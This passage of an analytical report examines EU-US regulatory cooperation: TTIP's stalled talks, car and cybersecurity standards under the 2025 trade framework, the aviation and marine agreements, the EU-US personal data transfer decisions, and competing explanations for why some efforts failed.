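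The defenders were right that the proposal contained no veto. The critics had a stronger point about delay, since either side could ask for exchanges that took up the other's officials' time. Alemanno expected TTIP to be the first trade agreement to back good regulatory practices with an enforcement mechanism. That mechanism could not have forced the EU to adopt an American rule, but the EU might have faced a complaint about how it had prepared its own. Nobody knows how often that would have happened, because the chapter never took effect.

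Secrecy helped TTIP's critics. EU governments did not publish the Commission's negotiating mandate until October 2014, more than a year into the talks and long after it had leaked. Outsiders also had no American text to read, so they could not judge what compromise the two sides were heading toward.

TTIP's plan to let foreign investors bring claims against governments before arbitrators instead of national courts caused even more anger than its regulatory provisions. The Commission consulted the public on investor claims in 2014 and received almost 150,000 replies, most of them hostile and submitted through campaign groups' websites. In 2015 it proposed a permanent investment court instead. That year a petition against TTIP and the EU's similar treaty with Canada passed three million signatures. Many signatories were probably objecting to the tribunals, but the regulatory chapter was part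 of the same treaty.

### How far the talks had got by January 2017

Negotiators held 15 rounds between July 2013 and October 2016. They were still exchanging new proposals on regulatory cooperation at the twelfth, in February 2016, according to the *Report of the 12th TTIP Round of Negotiations* (2016). On 17 January 2017, three days before Trump took office, the chief trade officials on both sides published the *U.S.-EU Joint Report on T-TIP Progress to Date*, which is the source for the table.

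| Subject | Reached by January 2017 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Offers to abolish duties on 97% of tariff lines | The most sensitive products |
| Making of new rules | Common ground on a number of good practices | The design of future cooperation, though with "good progress" |
| Product testing | Possible ways to reduce duplicate tests | How to treat standards and conformity assessment |
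| Cars | Detailed discussion of ways to make safety rules more compatible | Any agreed change to a rule |
| Medicines | Substantial progress on factory inspections | Final text, which the Americans signed two days later as a separate deal |
| Investment | Shared aim of protecting investors and the right to regulate | How to settle disputes |
| Data flows | Clearer view of the differences | Commitments compatible with privacy |

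Both officials had reason to present the talks favourably because they were leaving a record for their successors, but the report describes agreement mostly on procedures and aims. On regulation, it uses the phrases "identified possible mechanisms" and "discussed possible approaches". Work on cosmetics, pesticides, chemicals and engineering had not gone beyond discussion. After three and a half years, only the medicines work was close to a text that regulators could use.

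Trump's election was the immediate reason the talks stopped. According to a 2017 note from the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, the talks were expected to pause "for quite some time" because of the new administration. Trump withdrew the US from a similar treaty with Pacific countries in his first week in office, but never formally ended the TTIP talks.

But the talks were already in trouble in Europe. In August 2016 the German economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said they had in effect failed, and the French government called for an end to them. Alemanno had pointed out that TTIP would probably need the approval of national parliaments as well as the European Parliament. In October 2016 the regional government of Wallonia, in Belgium, held up the EU's less controversial treaty with Canada. A different American president might have kept TTIP going, but would still have had to settle the hardest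 subjects and then probably win the approval of all those parliaments.

In April 2019 EU governments declared the TTIP mandate obsolete and authorised narrower talks on industrial tariffs and conformity assessment. The next deal, in August 2020, was a small exchange of tariff cuts, best known for covering lobster. The Trade and Technology Council, which followed in 2021, did not try to revive TTIP.

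### Car safety: similar results, different tests

Cars looked like a good candidate for mutual recognition of rules, since both sides have strict safety laws and carmakers on both sides wanted a deal. The light truck that needed 100 special parts for Europe also came up in the TTIP debate, and Alemanno adds that the makers had to test 33 vehicle systems twice. The industry argued that the differences were historical accidents and that the two sets of rules protected people about equally well.

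Flannagan and colleagues tested this claim for the industry in *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (2015). They used detailed crash records from each side to model an occupant's risk of death or serious injury, then applied both models to the same mix of crashes. For front and side crashes like those on American roads, they put the risk at 2.3% in cars built to EU rules and 3.5% in cars built to American ones. For rollovers, they put it at 12.8% in the European cars and 7.1% in the American ones. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that each side's cars are safer in some kinds of crash.

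That result did not settle the argument, because cars that perform about as well on average can perform worse in the crashes one regulator cares about most. The figures also cover only people inside the car. The EU has rules limiting how badly a car's front can injure a pedestrian's head and legs, and the United States had no equivalent during the TTIP talks.

The crash tests differ too. In the traditional European frontal test, a car hits a crushable barrier with 40% of its front. In the main American one, it hits a rigid wall with its full width, and some American tests use dummies without seat belts because regulators wanted airbags to protect people who did not buckle up. A car's structure and airbags may need different tuning to pass each. The EU has since added a full-width test but kept the older one. Smaller differences also add cost, such as the rules for rear turn signals, which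 may be red in the United States but must be amber in Europe.

The two sides also check cars differently. Unlike the EU, the United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some of them afterwards and can order recalls. A common crash test would not have removed this difference.

Two United Nations agreements on vehicle rules reflect this split. Under the 1958 agreement, which the United States has never joined, countries accept each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement includes both the EU and the United States. Its members write global technical regulations together, but each decides whether and how to put them into its own law. TTIP's negotiators planned to do more through the 1998 agreement, and at one round the US Trade Representative's team proposed new text on cars. Accepting an existing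 European rule would still have required NHTSA to go through its normal procedure, with public comments and possible lawsuits. The joint report names no car safety rule that either side had agreed to accept.

### Cars in the 2025 trade framework

The Trump administration returned to the subject in its second term, this time with tariffs as leverage. In July 2025 Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland, and on 21 August the two sides published the joint statement in which they promised mutual recognition of car standards. According to Just Auto, the United States would cut its duty on European cars from 27.5% to 15%, and the EU would cut its own from 10% to zero.

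The promise on car standards had no such detail. AFP noted in *US tariffs deal stokes 'monster' pick-up fears in Europe* that the joint statement did not say which standards each side would recognise, or when. A Commission spokesman, Olof Gill, ruled out lowering EU standards. The EU could therefore accept cars built to American rules only where it considers those rules equally protective, which would be far less than the statement's wording suggests. The statement was also non-binding, as Digital Journal pointed out.

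Safety groups objected at once. In *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe's roads* (2025), the European Transport Safety Council accused the EU of having "waved the white flag on road safety", citing Europe's mandatory emergency braking and lane-keeping technology. In Transport & Environment's *Accepting US car standards would risk European lives*, campaigners and cities warned that the deal might also move jobs out of European plants. BMW, Mercedes and Stellantis already build cars in the United States to EU standards. If the EU accepted American standards, they could build those cars more cheaply and ship them to Europe. The campaigners have an interest in a dramatic forecast, but the carmakers would have a real incentive to move production.

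The first practical dispute was about pickup trucks, which enter Europe through case-by-case approval. Only about 7,000 were sold across Europe in 2024, according to AFP. On 16 December 2025, the lobby for General Motors, Ford and Stellantis complained to the US government that a draft EU reform of these approvals left out American safety standards and so contradicted the joint statement. The Commission told WardsAuto there was no contradiction, because it would adapt both approval systems once the two sides "will have agreed on a mutual recognition of car standards".

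Tariffs then took up most of the political attention. In May 2026 the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, warned that 25% tariffs on European cars and trucks would come "relatively soon" unless the EU ratified the deal (Claims Journal, 2026). The European Parliament approved the tariff cuts on 16 June by 440 votes to 151 (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*), and EU governments adopted them later that month (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*). The laws covered only tariffs, so they did not make American car standards valid in Europe.

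Meanwhile, the rules were diverging. Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, reported in July that American regulators were considering no longer requiring steering wheels in driverless cars, while the EU had begun to require a camera that watches the driver. By the end of November the two sides had still announced no agreement on car standards.

### The promise on cybersecurity

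The 2025 statement also contained two commitments on cybersecurity. The EU confirmed that American conformity assessment bodies could check wireless products against all the requirements of its Radio Equipment Directive, including cybersecurity requirements that had just begun to apply. An American laboratory could therefore assess whether a baby monitor sold in Germany protects its owner's data. This arrangement needed no new treaty because it used the telecoms annex of the 1998 MRA. The German Marshall Fund describes American bodies as "now authorized" for these checks, but each one must still be designated under the annex.

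The second commitment was weaker, because the two sides said only that they "will commit to negotiate" a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) on cybersecurity. The German Marshall Fund expects the agreement to include alignment of standards, which would go beyond an ordinary MRA, but the joint statement does not mention alignment.

A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) would mainly help American exporters. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require most connected devices and software to meet security rules, and some riskier products will need an outside assessment. The United States has no general equivalent for consumer products, only a voluntary label, so an MRA would spare European companies much less testing. The failed 1998 annex on electrical safety was imbalanced in the other direction. This time the EU would be asked to trust foreign laboratories for little in return,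 unless the deal gave it something else.

In July 2026, business groups on both sides of the Atlantic welcomed the start of the wider trade deal and urged both governments to deliver "with urgency" on their promises about non-tariff barriers (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber, BusinessEurope Welcome U.S.-EU Trade Pact*, 2026). They mentioned no agreement on cybersecurity.

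## Where has transatlantic regulatory cooperation lasted, and where was it struck down?

Transatlantic regulatory cooperation has lasted in aviation safety and marine equipment, where regulators on both sides already applied closely matched rules and could still refuse an unsafe product. Telecoms equipment, medicines inspections and laboratory data are similar. EU judges struck down two personal data arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because neither protected Europeans' data from American surveillance to the standard EU law requires. A third, from 2023, was still in force in November 2026, but an appeal against it was pending.

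| Case | What one side accepts | Shared standard | Regulators' incentive | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | The other authority's findings that an aircraft meets the rules | Similar airworthiness codes | Avoiding a repeat of years of engineering review | Either side gives notice; either authority can also ground an aircraft |
| Marine equipment | The other side's certificates for listed products | Rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Less duplicate approval work under rules both already enforce | Either side gives notice; a product can also lose its equivalence |
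| Personal data | The protection that participating American companies and US law give to Europeans' data | None in law, only principles that companies sign up to | Strong for trade officials, weak for data protection authorities | The Commission withdraws its decision or the EU court annuls it |

### Aviation: one authority certifies, the other validates

Before an airliner can carry passengers, an aviation authority has to certify that its design is safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. The EU and the United States signed an aviation safety agreement in 2008 that took effect in May 2011. Under it, the authority in the maker's home market certifies the design, and the other validates that certificate instead of starting again.

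When Boeing wants to sell a new model in Europe, the FAA reviews the design against American rules, and Boeing applies through the FAA for a European certificate. EASA's engineers study the design and choose what to examine themselves, such as new technology or features where American and European rules differ. They rely on the FAA for the rest, and the FAA can also check compliance with European requirements on EASA's behalf. EASA then issues its own certificate. Many smaller design changes and replacement parts need little or no second review. Each authority still applies its own code and makes its own decision, so the arrangement is one of reliance rather than mutual recognition of rules.

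Several things made cooperation on aviation safety easier than the 1998 MRA. The two aviation codes were already similar after decades of joint work. For aircraft designs, the FAA deals with a single EU agency, whereas OSHA had to consider laboratories picked by 15 governments. Each aviation authority also oversees a large manufacturer that needs the other's market, so holding up foreign aircraft without good reason would invite the same treatment of its own manufacturer's aircraft.

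Such arrangements help regulators but can also expose them to blame at home. Pérez and Dudley (2016), in *Experiences in International Regulatory Cooperation*, draw on a case study by Neil Eisner, a former lawyer at the US Department of Transportation, who lists acceptance of each other's approvals and help with investigations among the agreement's benefits. But Pérez and Dudley warn, as Chase does, that fear of blame may deter agencies from relying on foreign inspections, even to save money.

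In aviation, the failure came from the American side. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act for it, and EASA had validated the certificate in 2017. An international panel of aviation authorities, including EASA, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the system's effects hard to recognise.

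EASA suspended MAX flights in Europe on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA grounded the aircraft. It then declined to rely on the FAA's judgment of the repair. Its engineers reviewed the flight controls well beyond MCAS, and its pilots flew their own tests in September 2020. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021, on slightly different terms. For example, EASA let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and at first it prohibited certain high-precision landings.

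EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said in early 2021 that the agency would review American designs more closely and more independently. It needed no new agreement to do this, since it had always been able to choose what to examine. Congress had tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' certification staff in December 2020. EASA still relies on the FAA for much of the work, but checks more of the safety-critical systems itself. The agreement could survive a loss of trust because EASA could rely less on the FAA without leaving.

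### Marine equipment: agree on the rules first

The EU and the United States signed their marine equipment agreement in February 2004, and it took effect that July. A European maker of ships' compasses gets a certificate from a notified body showing that its product meets EU rules. Under the agreement, the US Coast Guard accepts that certificate if the type of compass is listed as one on which the two sides' rules are equivalent. The EU accepts Coast Guard approvals on the same terms.

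The marine agreement goes further than the 1998 mutual recognition agreement (MRA), under which a European laboratory had to test a product against American rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues call the marine agreement an "enhanced" MRA, meaning that governments aligned their rules before recognising each other's assessments. They aligned them at the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, whose safety conventions cover equipment on ships that sail between countries.

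Regulators had a practical reason to accept foreign approvals of ship equipment. A ship registered in Greece carries its lifeboats and compasses into American ports, and the Coast Guard generally accepts equipment that another government has approved under the IMO's rules. Accepting the same approval for equipment on an American ship was probably a small step. The Coast Guard was also the main American regulator for the failed annex on recreational boats, so its attitude alone cannot explain the difference.

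Because both sides base their rules on the IMO's, the agreement is also less likely to become outdated the way the boat annex did when EU law changed. When the IMO changes a requirement for ships, both sides normally have to change their own rules. If one side's rules for a product still diverged, the two could take that product off the list and keep the rest.

American food regulators have had less flexibility. Pérez and Dudley reported in 2016 that, under FDA policy, the agency could recognise the EU's food safety system as "comparable" only if the whole system qualified for every food the FDA regulates. Differences over cheese made from unpasteurised milk were therefore an obstacle to recognition for foods on which the two sides largely agreed.

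The marine agreement is good evidence that recognition is easier when the rules already match. It is weaker evidence that recognition helps trade, because governments rarely report how much companies use such agreements.

### Why personal data is different

EU law restricts sending personal data to other countries so that companies cannot escape privacy rules by moving it abroad. If the Commission decides that a country's protection is adequate, companies can send data there without further permission. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Commission has approved transfers only to American companies that promise to follow a set of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can take action against companies that break the promise.

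These decisions are a one-sided form of equivalence, since the United States does not have to recognise anything in return. They must also comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, makes the final ruling on whether they do. A company or citizen who disliked the 1998 MRA could only lobby a government, but one Facebook user's legal challenges led the Court to strike down two of these decisions.

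### Safe Harbor, 2000 to 2015

The Commission approved Safe Harbor on 26 July 2000. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, later complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook was sending European users' data to the United States, citing Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about National Security Agency surveillance. The authority rejected the complaint, partly because the Commission had already found American protection adequate, and an Irish court referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

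The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbor on 6 October 2015. It found that the Commission should have checked whether American law gave protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but had examined only the scheme itself (*The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision*, 2015). Safe Harbor bound companies but not the US government, and companies had to disregard its principles whenever these conflicted with American national security requirements. The Commission's decision mentioned no rules limiting the government's access to transferred data and no effective legal protection against it. The Court added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's messages compromises the essence of the right to private life.

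Negotiators needed changes in how the American government handled Europeans' data, which the Commerce Department could not make on its own. They could have lost the case even with perfect promises from companies, because the Court did not rule on whether the privacy principles themselves were good enough.

### Privacy Shield, 2016 to 2020

The Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, on 12 July 2016. This time the Commission assessed American surveillance law, and the US government created an ombudsperson in the State Department to hear Europeans' complaints. Schrems had meanwhile revised his complaint, and the Court annulled Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020.

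The Court found two main gaps. One was that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications, set no clear limits on the surveillance programmes it authorised and gave no guarantees to non-Americans. A presidential directive imposed some requirements on the agencies, but the US government conceded when the Court asked that Europeans could not enforce them before a judge. FRA's *CJEU Case C-311/13 / Judgment* (2020), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, reproduces the judgment's text on this point.

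The other gap was the lack of a remedy. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), the arrangement did not ensure that the ombudsperson was independent or that intelligence agencies had to obey the ombudsperson's decisions.

Data kept moving after the ruling because the Court upheld another tool, the standard contract clauses that European companies can sign with recipients abroad. These took more work, because an exporter has to check whether the recipient can honour the clauses under its own country's law. The authorities must stop a transfer if the data cannot be protected, so American surveillance can still be a problem for companies using the clauses. Companies went almost three years without a general arrangement for transfers to the United States.

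### The Data Privacy Framework since 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14086 on 7 October 2022 to answer the Court's objections. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, the order strengthened privacy safeguards on American intelligence gathering, and a Justice Department regulation created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The European Commission approved the new framework on 10 July 2023 in *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795*, against the non-binding advice of the European Parliament.

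Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the decision. The General Court refused on 3 September 2025. It accepted that the rules on appointing and dismissing members of the review court protected that court's independence, even though the executive had created it without an act of Congress. It also held that American agencies did not need prior approval to collect data in bulk, as long as judges could review the collection afterwards. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, disputing these points and the president's power to secretly update the purposes of bulk collection (Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025)).

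The framework faced a new problem on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The framework relies on the FTC as the independent supervisor of American companies, and the European Commission's decision had cited the commissioners' protection from dismissal. Schrems's campaign group counted 259 references to the FTC in the decision and asked the Commission to withdraw it (noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026)). The chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, was more restrained, asking the Commission on 31 July to assess closely whether the ruling affected the framework (Talus's *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026)).

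Officials on both sides defended the framework in November. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department saw no practical effect from the ruling, because the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and most complaints would be settled before reaching it. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and that the assessment was continuing. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework.

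Klingvall is right that this differs from the problem that ended the earlier arrangements, but that does not make it harmless. In his legal analysis *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Max Noll points out that the Court of Justice has required data protection authorities inside the EU to be independent even when they supervise only private companies. He argues that an adequacy decision therefore requires an independent supervisor. If so, Greenstein's point that the FTC still does its job is not a full answer, because it also matters who can dismiss its commissioners.

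Noll suggests that the president could restore the necessary independence through an executive order, as Biden did for the review court. Such an order could bind the executive until a president publicly repealed it. But Noll thinks the odds are low. President Trump has already removed the Democratic members of intelligence oversight bodies, who say their removal broke the order that the framework depends on.

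As of 19 November 2026, the Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, and Schrems had announced a new challenge but not filed it. Latombe's case concerns the facts as they stood in 2023, so a win for the Commission would not settle how the 2026 ruling on the FTC affects the framework.

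## Which explanations of the stalled efforts fit the record?

Two explanations fit the record best. In the efforts that stalled, the two sides lacked a full shared technical standard, and the regulators who had to rely on foreign work usually gained too little from it to justify checking it. Legal limits, bundled negotiations, elections, public distrust and easier alternatives each help explain some of the failures. The popular claim that Europe is precautionary and the United States is not explains less, because the more cautious regulator was often American.

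### Legal limits and regulators' incentives

Regulators often cite the law as the obstacle. The FDA said in 1998 that it had to keep the final decision on medical devices, and OSHA claimed the same power over European laboratories. According to TACD, the transatlantic consumer network, European regulators also conceded that recognising another country's product approvals would transfer authority they were not allowed to give up. TACD opposed such agreements, so it had reason to stress the point, but the EU and US still do not accept each other's approvals of new medicines.

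Most of the stalled agreements required much less than that. The device annex left the final decision to the FDA, so the agency's statutes cannot explain why it never listed any European assessors. The law was an obstacle in two other cases. Until 2012 the FDA could not give foreign inspectors a company's trade secrets without the company's consent, and judges struck down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

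A second explanation is that regulators had little to gain. Ahearn, Chase and other writers on transatlantic cooperation hold this view. ERIA, an economic research institute in Jakarta, lists gains for both sides as its first condition for success, based on case studies that the New Zealand government sponsored. Some regulators expected to be worse off. *Regulatory Cooperation Needs the Cooperation of the Regulators* (2014) reports that in June 2014 Robert Adler, acting chair of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, worried that TTIP would make it even harder for his agency to issue rules.

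This explanation separates the cases fairly well. The FCC was already opening its own testing to private laboratories, and aviation authorities avoid repeating years of engineering review. OSHA stood to gain nothing, and it had domestic support for refusing. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite a finding that the American electrical goods industry opposed the agreement because OSHA's certification system shielded it from foreign competitors.

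The FDA's case is hard to explain because it wanted help with inspections. It said it joined the 1998 agreement to make better use of its resources, but the help would have come only after a long assessment for which it had no extra money. By 2014 it could watch the EU audit the national inspectorates instead of designing its own assessment. Regulators seem to weigh the gain against the work of finding out whether they can trust the other side, and the EU had reduced that work.

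Fear of blame is a weaker explanation for why some efforts stalled and others succeeded, because it exists in all of them. Aviation regulators had the most to fear, yet their arrangement survived an actual failure with the Boeing 737 MAX. Fear of blame better explains why, in the successful cases, the regulator could always refuse or withdraw a product it thought unsafe.

### Sectors bundled to balance trade

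Pelkmans and Correia de Brito put much of the blame on how negotiators assembled the 1998 MRA. The EU added three sectors in which its companies were relatively competitive, to balance the expected gains, and the problems accumulated in those sectors. An FDA official said at the time that the agency would not compromise its health mission "for balance of trade purposes". TTIP negotiators repeated the approach on a larger scale, and the one part that came close to a final text, on medicines, went ahead only as a separate deal.

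Bundled annexes sometimes worked, however. The telecoms annex did, although it was in the same package as electrical safety. The annexes in the EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand, which each covered five sectors, also worked. OSHA would probably have been no more willing to trust European laboratories if electrical safety had had its own treaty.

Bundling more likely affected the choice of sectors. Negotiators who needed a balanced package had a reason to sign annexes that the responsible agencies did not want, so the package produced more failures than separate talks would have. Bundling also caused delays, as in 1996, when the medicines dispute held up all six sectors. Brookings' *Improving international regulatory cooperation in an age of trade skepticism* calls a trade agreement the most ambitious and probably the hardest route to regulatory alignment, and recommends less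 burdensome routes.

### Distant rules and missing standards

Pelkmans and Correia de Brito also argue that the two sides' rules were too far apart at the start. When rules differ widely, each regulator attaches so many conditions to foreign assessments that the other side sees the agreement as pointless. The Commission reached a similar view in 2004. Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that this is hard to avoid because recognition always comes with conditions, and governments have to agree on which differences are acceptable, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

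Negotiators sometimes could not agree on whose procedures should change. During the TTIP talks, US Trade Representative Michael Froman urged the EU to adopt more of the American approach to rule-making. Karel De Gucht, then the EU's trade commissioner, replied that neither side would succeed by imposing its system on the other, according to a Cato Institute paper.

Differences between EU and US rules do not fully explain the stalled efforts either. Canada evaluated the same 15 European inspection systems that the FDA did not, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues. It asked for factory certificates instead of full inspection reports, so the amount of proof a regulator demanded mattered as much as the differences in the rules. Chemicals regulation provides clearer evidence. The EU and the United States have had very different chemicals laws for decades, but they have accepted each other's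 laboratory studies throughout because both use the same OECD test methods. Cooperation failed on the parts of chemicals regulation that had no shared standard.

The lack of such a standard is therefore a better explanation than how much the rules differed. Marine equipment, aviation and, by 2017, medicines all had one. It also helps explain OSHA's resistance, which looks like the most stubborn in the record. The Center for Effective Government's *International Regulatory Cooperation* reports that OSHA adopted the United Nations system for labelling chemicals and expected it to save American companies $475 million a year. OSHA was thus willing to replace its own rules with an international standard, although the labels were an easier step than the 1998 annex because they did not require it to trust a foreign laboratory.

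Sectors with a shared standard are often those where an agreement adds least. Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that MRAs are easiest in lightly regulated markets, where a supplier's declaration might do the job more cheaply. They also cite estimates that technical barriers cost much more in telecoms, which has a working MRA, than in electronic goods, which have none.

### Is Europe precautionary and the United States not?

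Precaution means acting against a risk before the evidence of harm is complete. Many supporters and critics of precaution say Europe regulates this way while the United States waits for proof. If so, the two sides might have failed to converge because they disagree about how to treat uncertainty.

The American political scientist David Vogel gives the best-known version, in which the two sides changed places. From the early 1960s to the mid-1980s, the United States was generally the stricter regulator. It had tougher standards for approving new medicines and for car emissions, and it acted faster against leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. Since about 1990, Europe has been stricter on genetically modified food, hormones in beef, toxic chemicals and greenhouse gases. Ahearn, who summarises Vogel's argument, links the change to European food scandals in the 1990s and to American efforts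 to lower the cost of regulation for companies. Others add that the EU wrote the precautionary principle into its 1992 Maastricht Treaty.

Jonathan Wiener, an American legal scholar, and colleagues including James Hammitt and Brendon Swedlow argue that Vogel's examples come to mind because they were controversial, and that controversial rules are not typical. They drew a random sample of the risks that Europe and the United States regulate and compared how strictly each had treated them since 1970. On average the two were about equally precautionary. An index of European precaution relative to American rose by less than 6% after 1990. Europe became relatively more precautionary on some risks in the sample and the United States on others, while the balance on most stayed level.

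IRGC's *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017), a report from a research centre in Lausanne, sides with Wiener. It lists risks on which the United States has been stricter:

- mad cow disease, in beef and in donated blood
- fine particles in the air, including those from cars
- tobacco
- trans fats in food
- unpasteurised cheese and other dairy products

Both sides are cautious in the dispute over chlorine-washed chicken. American regulators allow the wash because it reduces salmonella, while European regulators restrict it and require checks for salmonella earlier in production. IRGC first wrote its report for the European Parliament's trade committee, but the report relies heavily on Wiener's research, so it does not independently confirm his findings.

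Vogel and Wiener measure different things, and both can be partly right. Wiener's random sample gives a rule about a minor hazard the same weight as REACH. That makes it a good test of whether Europe is more precautionary in general, and it shows that Europe is not. It is a poor guide to the few sectors that negotiators choose, which tend to be large and disputed. Vogel's cases are more like those sectors, and IRGC itself says that even unusual differences can create trade barriers.

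Precaution explains the stalled efforts poorly, even in Vogel's version. American regulators were stricter on electrical equipment, drug inspections and medical devices, the main failures of the 1998 agreement. The EU was stricter on chemicals and personal data, and which side was stricter on cars depended on the type of crash. Efforts stalled whichever side was stricter. The lasting agreements on marine equipment, aviation and drug inspections also date from 2004 to 2017, well after the change Vogel describes. IRGC found that the two sides were converging on how they license medicines, and it found no sign that their populations differ in their attitudes to risk.

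### Elections and public distrust

Elections clearly hurt TTIP. Donald Trump's victory stopped the talks, and *Brexit, Elections and Discourse* (2017) predicted that Germany's September election would keep the EU from resuming comprehensive trade negotiations that year. Ahearn describes a slower problem, in which public support for stricter regulation rises and falls at different times in the EU and the US, so one side is often tightening rules while the other is loosening them.

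Elections explain few of the other cases. OSHA began charging European laboratories under Bill Clinton, still disagreed with the EU over the annex under George W. Bush and rejected suppliers' declarations under Barack Obama. The Obama administration signed the medicines agreement, which took effect under Trump. Technical arrangements seem to survive changes of government better than trade treaties do, perhaps because few voters or politicians follow them.

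Consumer groups and some legal scholars favour distrust of the process itself as the explanation. Van Rooy (2022) argues in *Expertise and Legitimacy in Models of Regulatory Cooperation* that cooperation on future rules lacks legitimacy when officials discuss a draft early on with a foreign government and parliaments have little oversight. Van Rooy would give parliaments more control and interested groups firmer rights to take part, and would require the two governments to draw on shared scientific expertise.

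Distrust fits the record on TTIP and the dispute over its chemicals annex, where opponents were numerous and national parliaments would probably have had to approve the result. It does not explain the failure of the electrical safety and boats annexes, which drew little public attention. TACD criticised mutual recognition in general in 2001, but the telecoms annex kept operating. Distrust seems to stop agreements mainly when they need votes in a legislature. Distrust also depends on who takes part. The Center for Effective Government warned that cooperation too often becomes a race to the bottom, yet it praised the chemical labelling system, which trade unions had helped negotiate alongside governments and industry.

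### Routes that made a treaty unnecessary

Another explanation, from Pelkmans and Correia de Brito, is that companies and regulators found cheaper ways to get the same result. The preamble of the 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* already stated that the agreement was not meant to displace private arrangements between assessment bodies, and many exporters kept those arrangements. By 2004 the Commission had concluded that where a mutual recognition agreement ran late, a more efficient substitute had usually emerged in the market.

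Boats are the best example of an easier alternative to an agreement, because American builders stayed with the European certifiers they already used. For medical devices, cooperation among several countries' regulators replaced the annex, but only after the annex had failed. Easier alternatives explain why nobody tried very hard to rescue some agreements, but they explain less about why those agreements got into trouble. They do not explain the electrical safety case at all, since European manufacturers still had to use an OSHA-approved laboratory.

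Multilateral work has also helped bilateral agreements as often as it has replaced them. The marine equipment agreement depends on International Maritime Organization rules, and the FDA came to trust European inspectorates partly through criteria based on those of an international network. But the marine agreement covers only $150 million to $200 million in trade a year, according to Ahearn, compared with the more than $50 billion that governments advertised for the 1998 MRA.

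### The cases side by side

The table sets the explanations against twelve cases. The entries are judgements, and some of them could reasonably be different.

| Case | Outcome | Shared standard | Gain for regulators | Legal obstacle | Bundled with other sectors | Public opposition | Other routes for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical test data, 1981 | Works | Yes | Modest | No | No | Little | No |
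| Telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility, 1998 | Works | Largely | Yes | No | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Marine equipment, 2004 | Works | Yes | Yes | No | No | Little | Unclear |
| Aviation safety, 2008 | Works | Yes | Yes | No | No | Little | No |
| Medicines inspections, 2017 | Works | Yes | Yes | Removed in 2012 | No | Little | No |
| Electrical safety, 1998 | Never operated | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Little | For American exporters |
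| Recreational boats, 1998 | Stopped in 2006 | Partly | Little | No | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Medicines inspections, 1998 | Never operated | Partly | Yes, at high cost | Yes | Yes | Some | No |
| Medical devices, 1998 | Never operated | Partly | Yes, at high cost | No | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Chemicals in TTIP | No agreement | Partly | Little | Partly | Yes | Strong | No |
| Cars in TTIP | No agreement | No | Little | Slow procedures | Yes | Strong | No |
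| Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield | Struck down | No | Little | Yes | No | Strong | Yes |

The five arrangements that work all had a standard that both sides largely shared, some benefit for regulators, and no remaining legal obstacle. None of the seven failures had a full shared standard, the only one of these conditions missing from all of them. Two of the failures, medicines and medical devices in 1998, did offer the FDA a benefit, so a benefit alone was not enough.

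Bundling appears in six failures and one success. Strong public opposition appears only among the failures, but not in all of them. Electrical safety and boats met little opposition, and the 1998 annexes on medicines and medical devices met only some. Companies had other routes in both the failures and the successes. Support from top politicians, which advocates of cooperation often recommend, was also present in both. Presidents and chief executives backed the whole 1998 package, including the parts that never operated.

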